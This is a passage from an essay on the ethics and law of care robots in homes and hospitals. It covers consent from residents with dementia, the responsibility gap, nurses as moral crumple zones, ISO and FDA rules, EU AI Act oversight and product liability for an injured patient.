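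This argument supports only machines that the care recipient actually controls. In Sparrow's fictional home, some residents steer their own wheelchairs and others sit in wheelchairs that drive themselves. The hardware is the same, but the second group have lost the independence that the first group gained. Likewise, a washing robot that starts at 7 a.m. to fit the home's schedule may be convenient for the staff, but it gives the resident no more control than a carer who arrives at the same time.

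### A robot or nobody

Developers often justify care robots by pointing to the shortage of carers. The argument has two premises: some people will go without necessary help if they have to wait for a human carer, and a robot could give them adequate help. If both are true, anyone who refuses the robot on their behalf also harms them. For example, a person who can't get out of bed without help may develop pressure ulcers while others debate whether a robot would respect her dignity.

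Sparrow and Sparrow reject the choice between a robot and no carer because it leaves out other options. A society could pay carers more, provide human care for fewer hours, or spend research money on something other than robots. They propose asking a representative group of older people to compare robots with all these options, after they have had time to question both roboticists and critics. The Sparrows expect the group to reject most of the proposed uses of robots.

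This is a good reply to a government deciding what to fund over the next ten years, but it is much less useful to a manager who has one carer on duty tonight and can't raise wages before morning. Her choice may really be between the robot and nobody. But using the robot to cope with a shortage can make the shortage permanent. If a robot covers the night shift in January because two carers are ill, the home might not advertise for another carer in March. A manager who uses a robot for this reason could at least record each occasion as a staffing failure, so that the home's owners and inspectors can see how often it happens.

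The argument also depends heavily on what "adequate" means. The prototypes in the dressing trials failed to clear some snags and needed a person nearby to help. Using one because no carer was available would mean using it without the person its safety depended on.

### The resident who pulls away

Suppose a resident with moderate dementia agreed last month to let a robot wash her, but today she pulls her arm away when it touches her. She may be in pain, the water may be cold, she may not recognise the machine, or she may simply not want a wash.

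If a patient with dementia is frightened by a wash she agreed to last month, her earlier agreement doesn't settle whether it should continue. Consent can be withdrawn, and a patient without dementia who changed her mind halfway through a wash would be entitled to stop it. Some would give more weight to the earlier decision of the patient with dementia because she may have understood the question better then. That could be reasonable for a major treatment decision that she had thought about for years, but it is a poor reason to continue a wash that is frightening her now.

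The table applies the four views to her.

| View | What the robot does first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Care is a human relationship | Stops | A carer takes over, finds out what is wrong and decides with her whether to go on |
| Robots should extend what people can do without reducing contact | Stops and asks permission again | The robot explains what it is doing, and calls a carer if she still objects |
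| The person should control the machine | Stops, because her movement counts as a command | Nothing more until she asks for it |
| An adequate robot is better than no care | Stops | The robot tries again later, and the wash becomes more urgent the longer she goes without one |

All four views support stopping, so a rule that the robot must stop when a resident pulls away is a sensible minimum. They differ on what should happen in the next five minutes, which the rule doesn't cover. If the robot stops for good, the resident may be left wet and cold on a shower chair, and she could slip if she tries to get up. If it waits and starts again each time she relaxes, it may wear her down until she gives in. A therapist who encourages a reluctant resident can judge from her reaction whether another attempt is fair.

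The rule also treats a lack of resistance as agreement, so a resident who freezes in fear or is too weak to pull her arm away would be washed against her will. Sharkey and Sharkey propose requiring a robot to ask permission before it touches or moves anyone, which deals with part of this problem. But some people with dementia say yes to every question, and others can't follow the question. For them, a familiar carer has to watch for signs of distress, and the robot needs to stop when the carer tells it to.

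The principle of doing no harm doesn't settle the case either. Hutler and colleagues explain that in medical ethics it mainly forbids causing harm directly and is less strict about allowing harm through inaction. A robot that followed it literally would always stop. Missing one wash is harmless for most people, but after several days, or if she is lying in urine, the harm from doing nothing may outweigh the distress of a short wash. Somebody then has to decide whether to wash her despite her resistance, and with how much force. Carers already face this decision, and they can change their approach halfway through, sing to her, or come back with the colleague she likes.

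Sharkey and Sharkey think even gentle restraint by a robot could be a step towards "authoritarian robotics", partly because the machine would first have to correctly identify what is dangerous. They prefer an approach that engineers used in a flat for a man with dementia. If he left the cooker on, the system switched it off, but he could override it. If he went to the front door at night, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, the system alerted the care staff but didn't lock the door. His sleep and continence improved.

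The engineers had studied one man's habits in detail and consulted his daughter and carers, so the system suited him but might not suit his neighbour. A washing robot could follow the same order of steps, prompting the resident first and then involving a carer. Her daughter's voice might calm a resident in the shower, but it could also make her think her daughter was in the room, which raises the problem of deception again.

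On balance, the robot should stop, keep her warm and supported, and call a carer who can reach her within a minute or two. The home should not count last month's agreement as consent to continue. If no carer can come, the home should not have started the wash, because it had no acceptable plan for a refusal. This makes robotic washing much less useful for residents with dementia on understaffed night shifts, when a home would most want it.

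### Trusting a machine or relying on it

The resident in the shower depends on the robot, but it isn't obvious that she can trust it in the full sense. People rely on a chair to hold their weight, and if it breaks they may be hurt and disappointed, but not betrayed. If a carer promises to come straight back and then leaves a resident on the toilet for an hour, the resident may well feel betrayed, because she expected the carer to take the promise seriously. Many philosophers think trust requires this kind of expectation, and conclude that people can rely on robots but not trust them.

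In *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, Kropf (2025) agrees that robots currently lack feelings and moral judgement, but thinks a technical form of trust is still possible. He distinguishes trusting someone in general from trusting someone with a particular thing. A resident could trust a robot to lift her gently out of bed without trusting it as she would a friend. He also doubts that the line between disappointment and betrayal is as sharp as it seems.

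Trust makes people vulnerable, since whoever they trust can let them down. Kropf argues that it can also make them less vulnerable, and he considers three sources of vulnerability identified by the sociologist Barbara Misztal. The first is that people depend on others. Kropf says that a robot gives them more options, so a woman who trusts it to help her out of bed can get up. The second is that people can't predict the future. He argues that she can hand over a task that worries her to a machine that is more predictable than a person. The third is that past experience affects whom people can trust now. In his view, choosing to trust expresses her freedom and may help her leave a bad experience behind.

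The third point is the most interesting for personal care. A woman whom a carer once handled roughly may tense up whenever anyone touches her. She might find a robot easier to accept, because it has no temper or grudges and few people have bad memories of one, though it could still hurt her by accident. Kropf's argument is a reason to run a trial to test whether this happens often.

His second point is weaker, because he describes robots as working within a predefined protocol. That fits the rule-based Care-O-bot but not robots that use learned controllers or language models. His first point also needs qualifying. A woman who can now get out of bed may also fall when the robot lowers her, and while she depends less on staff, she now depends on a machine and whoever maintains it.

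The people who make the robot and run the care home matter more than the dispute about the word "trust". Even if a robot can't betray anyone, its maker can, for example by hiding a fault, and so can a manager who promises that someone will always be on call and then cuts the night shift. A resident can reasonably place moral trust in these people and rely on the robot itself to the extent that tests justify. They owe her an explanation if the robot drops her.

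### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines may leave nobody who can fairly give that explanation as the person at fault. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen the result.
2. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning cannot fully control or predict what it will do.
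3. Such a machine will therefore sometimes cause harm that nobody could have controlled or foreseen.
4. The machine itself is not something that people can sensibly blame.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody is to blame.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true, but the second is ambiguous. The makers of a dressing robot can predict that some sleeves will snag and that the robot will sometimes pull too hard, even if they can't predict which sleeves will snag. Blame for carelessness ordinarily requires only that someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, and a hazard table is written evidence that someone did. The gap is therefore smaller than the argument suggests. It covers harms of a kind that a careful analysis would have missed and harms that remain after everyone has taken reasonable precautions.

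A doctor isn't to blame when a patient dies from an allergy that nobody could have known about. A learning machine is different because somebody chose to give up some control over it. If unpredictability were a complete excuse, a company could reduce its responsibility by understanding its product less. People who decide to put an unpredictable machine next to a frail person can be blamed for that decision even if they couldn't foresee the particular injury.

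One reply to Matthias is to assign responsibility in advance. Kropf uses a common formula in which A is responsible to B for X, judged by a standard Y. For the washing robot, the care home's manager could be responsible to the resident for safe supervision, judged by the home's care plan. Kropf sometimes puts the robot in the place of A, but admits that it can't justify itself to B. Whoever answers to an injured resident must be able to explain what happened, so only a person or an organisation can be A.

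Another reply is to share responsibility. The maker would answer for the force limit, the home for staffing and maintenance, and the carer for how she responded to an alarm. This reflects the fact that accidents usually have several causes. But if each party is responsible for only one part, each can blame the others, and nobody may be responsible for a fault in how the parts fit together. If the home bought a robot whose alarm gives two minutes' warning and stationed the carer three minutes away, she would arrive too late even though neither she nor the alarm had failed. One party therefore has to be responsible for the whole arrangement.

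A third reply places this responsibility on whoever deploys the machine. Hutler and colleagues defend the Partnership Principle, which forbids a person to use an autonomous robot for a task unless she reasonably believes that the robot won't violate her own moral, ethical or legal obligations. If a driver's autonomous car runs over someone's foot, he can't excuse himself by saying that the car followed different principles. They make an exception for trivial harm, such as a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into a toe.

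Kropf seems to disagree, writing that people who hand over responsibility for a task cannot be morally blamed if it isn't carried out. That may be true of a resident who trusts a robot to bring her medicine, but it can't be true of a nurse or a care home. They already had a duty to the resident, and they can't end it by giving the task to a machine that has no duty to her.

The same distinction helps with a puzzle from Sharkey and Sharkey, who ask whether to blame an older man or his powered suit if he kicks a nurse while wearing it. If he meant to kick her, he is responsible, as he would be without the suit. If the suit turned a twitch into a kick, the question is whether the person who decided it was safe for him to wear is responsible.

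Under these replies, no one is guilty of a harm they couldn't have prevented, but someone still has to investigate, explain, apologise and put things right. That is enough for most practical purposes. A family that wants to know who was at fault may still be told that nobody was. The law on compensation is a separate matter.

### The nurse who takes the blame

In practice, an injured resident's family may be more likely to hear that the nurse was at fault than that nobody was. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built or bought it.

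Suppose a nurse is on call for three washing robots. One calls her because a resident is bleeding, and while she is there, another holds a frightened man in place for four minutes. The log shows that she acknowledged the second alarm but didn't come. The home had decided that one nurse could look after three robots, although two residents were bound to need her at once eventually. An investigator who read only the log would miss that decision and conclude that she was slow.

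The Therac-25 operator in Texas was in a similar position. An inquiry that stopped at her decision to press "proceed" would have overlooked the programming error and the missing interlocks.

Nurses often insist that they remain accountable. In this view, a nurse's professional duty to her patient can't pass to an algorithm, because a program can't hold a licence, give reasons or answer to the patient. Some of the Istanbul nurses said similar things, and with good reason. If "the computer told me to" were an acceptable excuse, nurses would have less incentive to check whether a dose made sense, and patients could no longer count on anyone to do so.

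The two ideas are compatible if accountability is limited to what a nurse can actually judge and control. *NAVIGATE-AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many nurses may be far from that position. It cites one study in which 41% of nurses knew little about AI and another in which none of the nursing staff had formal training in it. A further review found that nurses had mostly been left out of designing these systems. It is unfair to make a nurse the last safeguard against a program that she had no part in choosing and was never taught to question.

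Alqaisi and colleagues offer a seven-part memory aid for nurses who have to judge an AI recommendation at the bedside. It might help, but a panel of 31 professionals gave it an average relevance score of 0.78, below the target of 0.90, and no one has yet tested whether it changes what nurses do. It could even make the crumple zone worse if a hospital handed out the aid and then blamed any nurse who missed an error. The researchers also ask managers to provide training, set clear routes for escalating concerns and involve nurses in buying the systems. These measures would do more to give nurses real control.

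A fair investigator would ask whether the nurse could have noticed the problem in time, stopped the machine, and refused to use it without being punished. If she could have done all three but ignored the alarm, she bears some of the blame. If she missed the alarm because she was in another room with a bleeding resident while the home had her watching three robots, the person who approved that arrangement should explain it to the family.

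## What standards and the law require, and who pays for harm

A home that puts one nurse in charge of three washing robots may owe an injured resident's family an explanation, but whether it owes them money is a legal question. Before a care robot is sold, the law obliges its maker to show that it meets requirements that depend on its purpose. After an injury, a court decides who pays, sometimes without finding anyone at fault.

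### The standard for robots that are not medical devices

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) covers three types of robot. Mobile servant robots fetch and carry, physical assistant robots help a person to move or lift, and person carrier robots transport someone. For each type, the standard describes the main hazards and sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and information for users. It excludes medical devices, toys, industrial robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h.

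The standard allows robots to touch people, but in 2014 its drafters had little basis for deciding how much force to allow. ISO warns that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions existed at the time. A team looking for a safe force for pulling on an 80-year-old's stiff shoulder would probably have had no better data. This may help to explain why two laboratories stopped their dressing robots at different forces, one at 18 newtons and the other at 35.

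ISO's overdue revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, entered the formal approval stage as a final draft on 24 July 2025. ISO still listed it as a draft in June 2026, so the 2014 edition remained in force. The new edition would cover service robots in general, including commercial ones, but would still exclude medical uses.

BSI's *Robotics*, the proposal for the revision, admits that people had little experience of such robots in 2014 and that the standard did not distinguish enough between types. It also argues that some requirements did not reflect what the available parts could do, and promises "realistic" ones. This could mean clearer requirements that more makers can follow, or requirements limited to what today's sensors can do.

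The contents of the 2024 draft look promising for personal care, with sections on autonomous decisions, physical contact, controlling several robots from one device, and wearable robots that push a joint beyond its range. The required reliability of a safety function would depend on how severe an injury could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. Someone with one arm in a sleeve can't step out of the way, so a force limiter on a dressing robot should have to be more reliable than one on a delivery robot.

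However, the European version of the draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), sets no requirements for transporting people. If the final text keeps this exclusion, the makers of a robot that carries residents to the bathroom will need another standard for the robot's riskiest task.

Makers don't have to follow ISO standards. But if a maker follows a standard that the European Commission has formally recognised, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Courts may also treat a standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done.

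### A feeding robot crosses the border

Suppose a company makes a robotic arm that lifts food from a plate to a person's mouth, using a camera to find the mouth. The table shows the arm's likely legal status under four declared purposes.

| Declared purpose | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Feeding anyone who wants their hands free | Not a medical device |
| Counting mouthfuls so that the kitchen can plan portions | Not a medical device |
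| Feeding people who cannot use their arms | A medical device in the EU, because it compensates for a disability. In the US, it depends on whether the company claims a medical purpose |
| Detecting swallowing problems and warning of choking | A medical device in both |

In the last row, a set of medical standards replaces ISO 13482. Under ISO 14971, the company estimates the probability and severity of each possible harm, reduces the risks and keeps checking them after sale. IEC 60601-1 covers electrical safety and "essential performance", meaning the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The choking alarm would probably be one of these. IEC 62304 sets out how to develop and maintain the software. A more specific standard, IEC 80601-2-78, covers medical robots that help with rehabilitation or compensate for an impairment.

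The company also needs clinical evidence that the alarm works. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body would have to review the device before sale. A medical device that is also a machine must also meet machinery safety requirements where these are more specific than the medical device rules about a hazard, such as crushing a finger.

The medical rules give the company a reason to leave out the choking alarm. Without the alarm, the company can avoid those rules and bring the robot to market sooner, at least if it sells the robot to people who could feed themselves. A disclaimer alone isn't enough to avoid the rules, because regulators also look at the company's advertising and instructions. But a robot without the alarm gives no warning when a resident starts to choke, even though its camera is pointed at her face.

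### The FDA's two axes

The US FDA is considering how to judge medical devices that use generative AI, which can produce different text or plans each time. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance or policy, even in draft, and does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

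The paper suggests placing each function on two axes. The first runs from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. The second measures how directive or autonomous the function is and, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), has four positions: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A program that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would pose less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

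The table places three examples from personal care on the axes, assuming that each uses generative AI and counts as a medical device.

| Function | Activity | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates a resident's risk of malnutrition from notes on her meals | Informs without directing | Moderate, because staff may overlook her weight loss for some weeks |
| Tells a woman at home how much long-acting insulin to take tonight | Directs an action | Severe, because too much could kill her |
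| Plans and carries out the dressing of a stroke patient while a nurse supervises | Acts under supervision | Serious but seldom fatal, such as an injured shoulder |

The insulin adviser needs strict testing even though it only produces words. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA places advice on adjusting insulin high on the grid, and that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. The FDA may also rate functions meant for patients as riskier because patients often can't check the output.

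The dressing robot is harder to classify because its level of supervision can change during a shift. If the nurse goes to help another patient, the robot is in practice unsupervised, though its maker registered it as supervised. A sensible version of the framework would classify it by the supervision that wards actually provide.

The FDA suggests gathering evidence in two stages, similar to the way doctors are trained. The company would first run benchmark tests of the device's knowledge and safety, then evaluate it clinically. The clinical evaluation could involve running the device on old cases, running it silently alongside clinicians, testing it with actors as patients, or conducting a full trial. The company would test the finished device rather than the underlying AI model. The clinical stage matters because people using chatbots identified a relevant condition far less often than the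 same chatbots did alone, and benchmarks could easily miss that gap.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of a product, whereas monitoring continues as the product changes. That is true, but monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. The approach seems reasonable for the malnutrition estimate, provided clinicians check a sample of its outputs rather than just wait for complaints. It would be a poor choice for the insulin adviser, because the first serious mistake could be fatal.

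Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make the trade often. Its guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps for other devices, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She also thinks the paper should have started with how companies should set requirements for a device whose output varies, because nobody can judge a test result without them.

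Comments closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so its support suggests industry won't much resist the basic idea.

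Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. The maker of the dressing robot could place the robot on the grid and still not know whether to test it on 12 patients or 1,200.

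### European rules on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs a notified body's review, as most diagnostic software does.

The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and stop the system "in a safe state". A button that only cuts the power would not be enough for a robot supporting a patient's weight.

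A separate article requires the hospital or care home to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how many machines one person may watch, or requires anyone to measure how many errors that person catches. A maker could perhaps meet the duty on automation bias with a warning in the manual, although experiments suggest that awareness of the bias alone doesn't stop people from accepting wrong advice.

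The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to care robots or diagnostics. In July 2026, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. According to the European Parliament, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* puts medical devices in the second group. The Act lists emergency triage as a stand-alone use, so the earlier date may apply to some triage programs.

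Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also notes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the original Act, such a system has to comply only if its maker later changes its design significantly. In 2030, a care home could therefore be using a robot that never had to meet Article 14.

The Omnibus also treats machines and medical devices differently. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, which covers machine safety in general. The Commission has to write these requirements, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says they must apply from 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and medical device law. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission can limit the AI Act's application where medical device law already has similar requirements.

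Article 14 would therefore apply directly to the version of the feeding robot with a choking alarm, but not to the version that feeds people who want their hands free. The second version would have to meet whatever oversight rules the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.

In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, welcomes the change for machinery, which it estimates will save a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year. It complains that medical technology companies still face overlapping duties. The complaint is partly fair, because duplicate paperwork protects nobody. But medical device law has only general rules on user error and no specific rule on automation bias, so the Commission should not treat those rules as a substitute for Article 14.

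### An injured shoulder: claims against the nurse and the hospital

Suppose a robot on a rehabilitation ward is dressing a woman who has had a stroke. One nurse supervises three such robots, as the maker's brochure recommends. Another patient faints, and the nurse goes to help him. The woman's sleeve catches, and the robot pulls for nine seconds at 30 newtons. This is below its limit of 35 newtons, which the maker based on tests with healthy volunteers. The woman cries out, but the robot doesn't respond to her voice, and it injures her shoulder.

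In Britain, the United States and other common-law countries, she could sue for negligence. She would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and caused her injury by doing so.

The nurse plainly owed her a duty, but a reasonable nurse would go to a patient who has fainted. The claim would be stronger if the nurse had been trained to pause the robot on the way out and could have done so with one touch.

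The woman would also have to prove that the nurse's absence made a difference. In the dressing trials, even wearers who expected a snag were late to stop a robot with its protections switched off. The nurse's lawyer could argue that 30 newtons would not have looked alarming and that the nurse would not have stopped the robot in time even from the bedside. The woman's lawyer would reply that nine seconds is long enough to hear a cry and press a button. The outcome might depend on when the woman cried out.

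The hospital is a better target for a claim because, as the nurse's employer, it normally has to pay for her negligence at work. It may also have been negligent. With one nurse for three robots, two patients were likely to need her at once sooner or later, so the hospital would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

The hospital could reply that the FDA allows one person to supervise three Alettas, but the comparison is weak because Aletta detaches its needle if the patient moves too much, whereas this robot kept pulling. A better defence is that it followed the advice in the maker's brochure, but a hospital knows its own patients, and it would have to explain why it applied a general ratio to people with damaged shoulders.

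If the court finds that both the nurse and the hospital acted reasonably, the woman gets no compensation through this kind of claim, however badly she was hurt.

### Claims against the maker

Under product liability law, liability depends on whether the robot was defective rather than whether anyone was careless, though in practice the two can overlap. In the United States, the rules vary by state. The woman would typically argue that the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, such as a lower force limit for stroke patients or a microphone that stopped the robot when she cried out. She could also argue that the brochure should have warned against leaving her unwatched.

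An injured patient's chances of suing successfully may depend on how the robot reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have full FDA premarket approval. Devices cleared through the lighter 510(k) route generally don't have this protection, so a patient may find it easier to sue over a device that the agency examined less closely.

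The EU has had liability without fault since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. The new Product Liability Directive settles this by treating software as a product however the company supplies it, and it treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). An injured person doesn't have to prove fault, but must still prove a defect, damage and a link between the two (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026).

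Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) states that the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, whenever the claim is made. If the hospital started using the robot in October 2026, the old rules would generally apply even to an injury in 2030. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) expects both sets of rules to operate in parallel for about ten years.

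If the new rules apply, the maker would first argue that the robot worked as designed, since it never exceeded 35 newtons. The woman would reply that the design itself was defective. People may expect a robot sold for stroke patients to be safe for them, and a court can take the needs of the intended users into account. The 35-newton limit looks weak by that test because it was based on healthy volunteers.

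She would need the maker's records to prove it. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose what is necessary and proportionate. Germany's version of the law also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as a software supplier or a market regulator, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the maker disobeys a disclosure order, the court presumes that the robot was defective, and the burden shifts to the maker to rebut this.

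A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the woman shows that the defect or link is likely. This could help her considerably if the robot used a learned controller, because even its developers might struggle to explain why the robot kept pulling.

Suppose instead that the robot was safe on delivery, but an update six months later raised its force limit. Under the old rules, the maker could argue that the defect arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect was caused by a software update under the maker's control or by the maker's failure to supply a necessary safety update.

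The maker would probably also blame the absent nurse. Under the directive, someone else's contribution to the injury does not reduce the maker's liability to the woman. She could recover the full amount from the maker, which could then try to recover part of it from the hospital. This is much better for her than waiting while the two argue about their shares.

The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a lasting fear of being dressed might qualify, but the humiliation of being left half undressed probably would not. She normally has three years to claim from when she learns of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. She cannot start a claim more than ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly.

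How quickly she benefits depends on where she lives. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026. Spain was still at an early stage that month. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although the government expected to meet the deadline.

Britain is considering a similar change. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to report late that year, so a British patient can't rely on the proposal yet.

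### Makers who accept liability

Makers could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing in advance to pay for harm. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and system failure, for instance by buying medical liability insurance. Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued for the same policy. A family doctor's staff take the eye photographs, but the doctor never interprets them, so it would be odd to treat a missed case of eye disease as the doctor's mistake.

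There is also an economic argument for making the maker pay for harm. In an invented example, a program tests 100,000 people a year and misses 1,000 cases, and one miss in 100 leads to a payment of $300,000. The payments total $3 million a year, or $30 a test. A maker that had to pay this would save $1.5 million a year by halving the misses, which is a strong reason to improve the program. If clinics paid instead, the cost would be spread across hundreds of them, and none could change the software.

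A maker's promise to accept liability can still offer less protection than it seems to. The maker might exclude any case in which the photograph was slightly blurred or the clinic skipped a step in the manual. A small company might go bankrupt after one systematic error, so its promise is worth only as much as its insurance. A contract between a maker and a clinic also doesn't prevent the patient from suing the clinic.

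The proposal suits diagnostics better than it suits robots that touch people. A retinal diagnostic program analyses an image and can reject one of poor quality. The maker of a dressing robot doesn't control how many nurses are on the ward or whether anyone has recorded a patient's painful shoulder. The maker could reasonably accept liability for the robot's force limit and for the staffing ratio in its brochure, with the hospital responsible if it departs from that ratio.

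American lawmakers have not decided who should pay. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the AMA returned to the subject in October, warning that unclear rules could leave patients without compensation and physicians blamed for systems they can't adequately oversee or overrule. The same day, Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act, whose only provision on liability would require a public meeting to recommend how to divide it among providers, developers, insurers and others. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of 2026, so someone else would have to take the bill forward.

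### Event recorders

Whichever route the injured woman takes, she has to establish what happened in those nine seconds. She may not remember, and the nurse was with another patient. Medical Xpress' *More transparency needed in human-robot interactions in nursing care, researchers say* (2024) describes a recorder that researchers in Munich and Graz developed for GARMI, a care robot. The recorder logs the whole interaction and reconstructs it as an anonymised virtual scene so that investigators can see what went wrong. The researchers consider this especially important for older people and people with disabilities, who may find it hard to explain what happened themselves.

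For the shoulder case, a useful recorder would store the force and the arm's position many times a second, along with the sound of the cry, the software version and every alarm. It should also record how many robots the nurse was supervising and what the others were doing, so that an investigator doesn't blame her for the hospital's staffing decision.

A recorder that films people being washed or dressed seriously intrudes on their privacy. A virtual scene reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it, because staff would still know whose room it was. Managers might also use the records to monitor how fast nurses work. A hospital could limit both problems by storing movement data instead of video and allowing access only after an injury or a complaint. Letting the maker hold the only copy would be unwise, since the maker may later be the defendant.

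European law already requires some record-keeping, but the minimum retention period can be shorter than the time allowed for claims. When the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, systems will have to log events automatically, and hospitals will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. An injured person generally has three years to claim under the new liability directive. If she consults a lawyer after eight months, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the log. It would cost very little to keep the records of any session that ended in an injury, a complaint or an emergency stop until the time for claims has run out.
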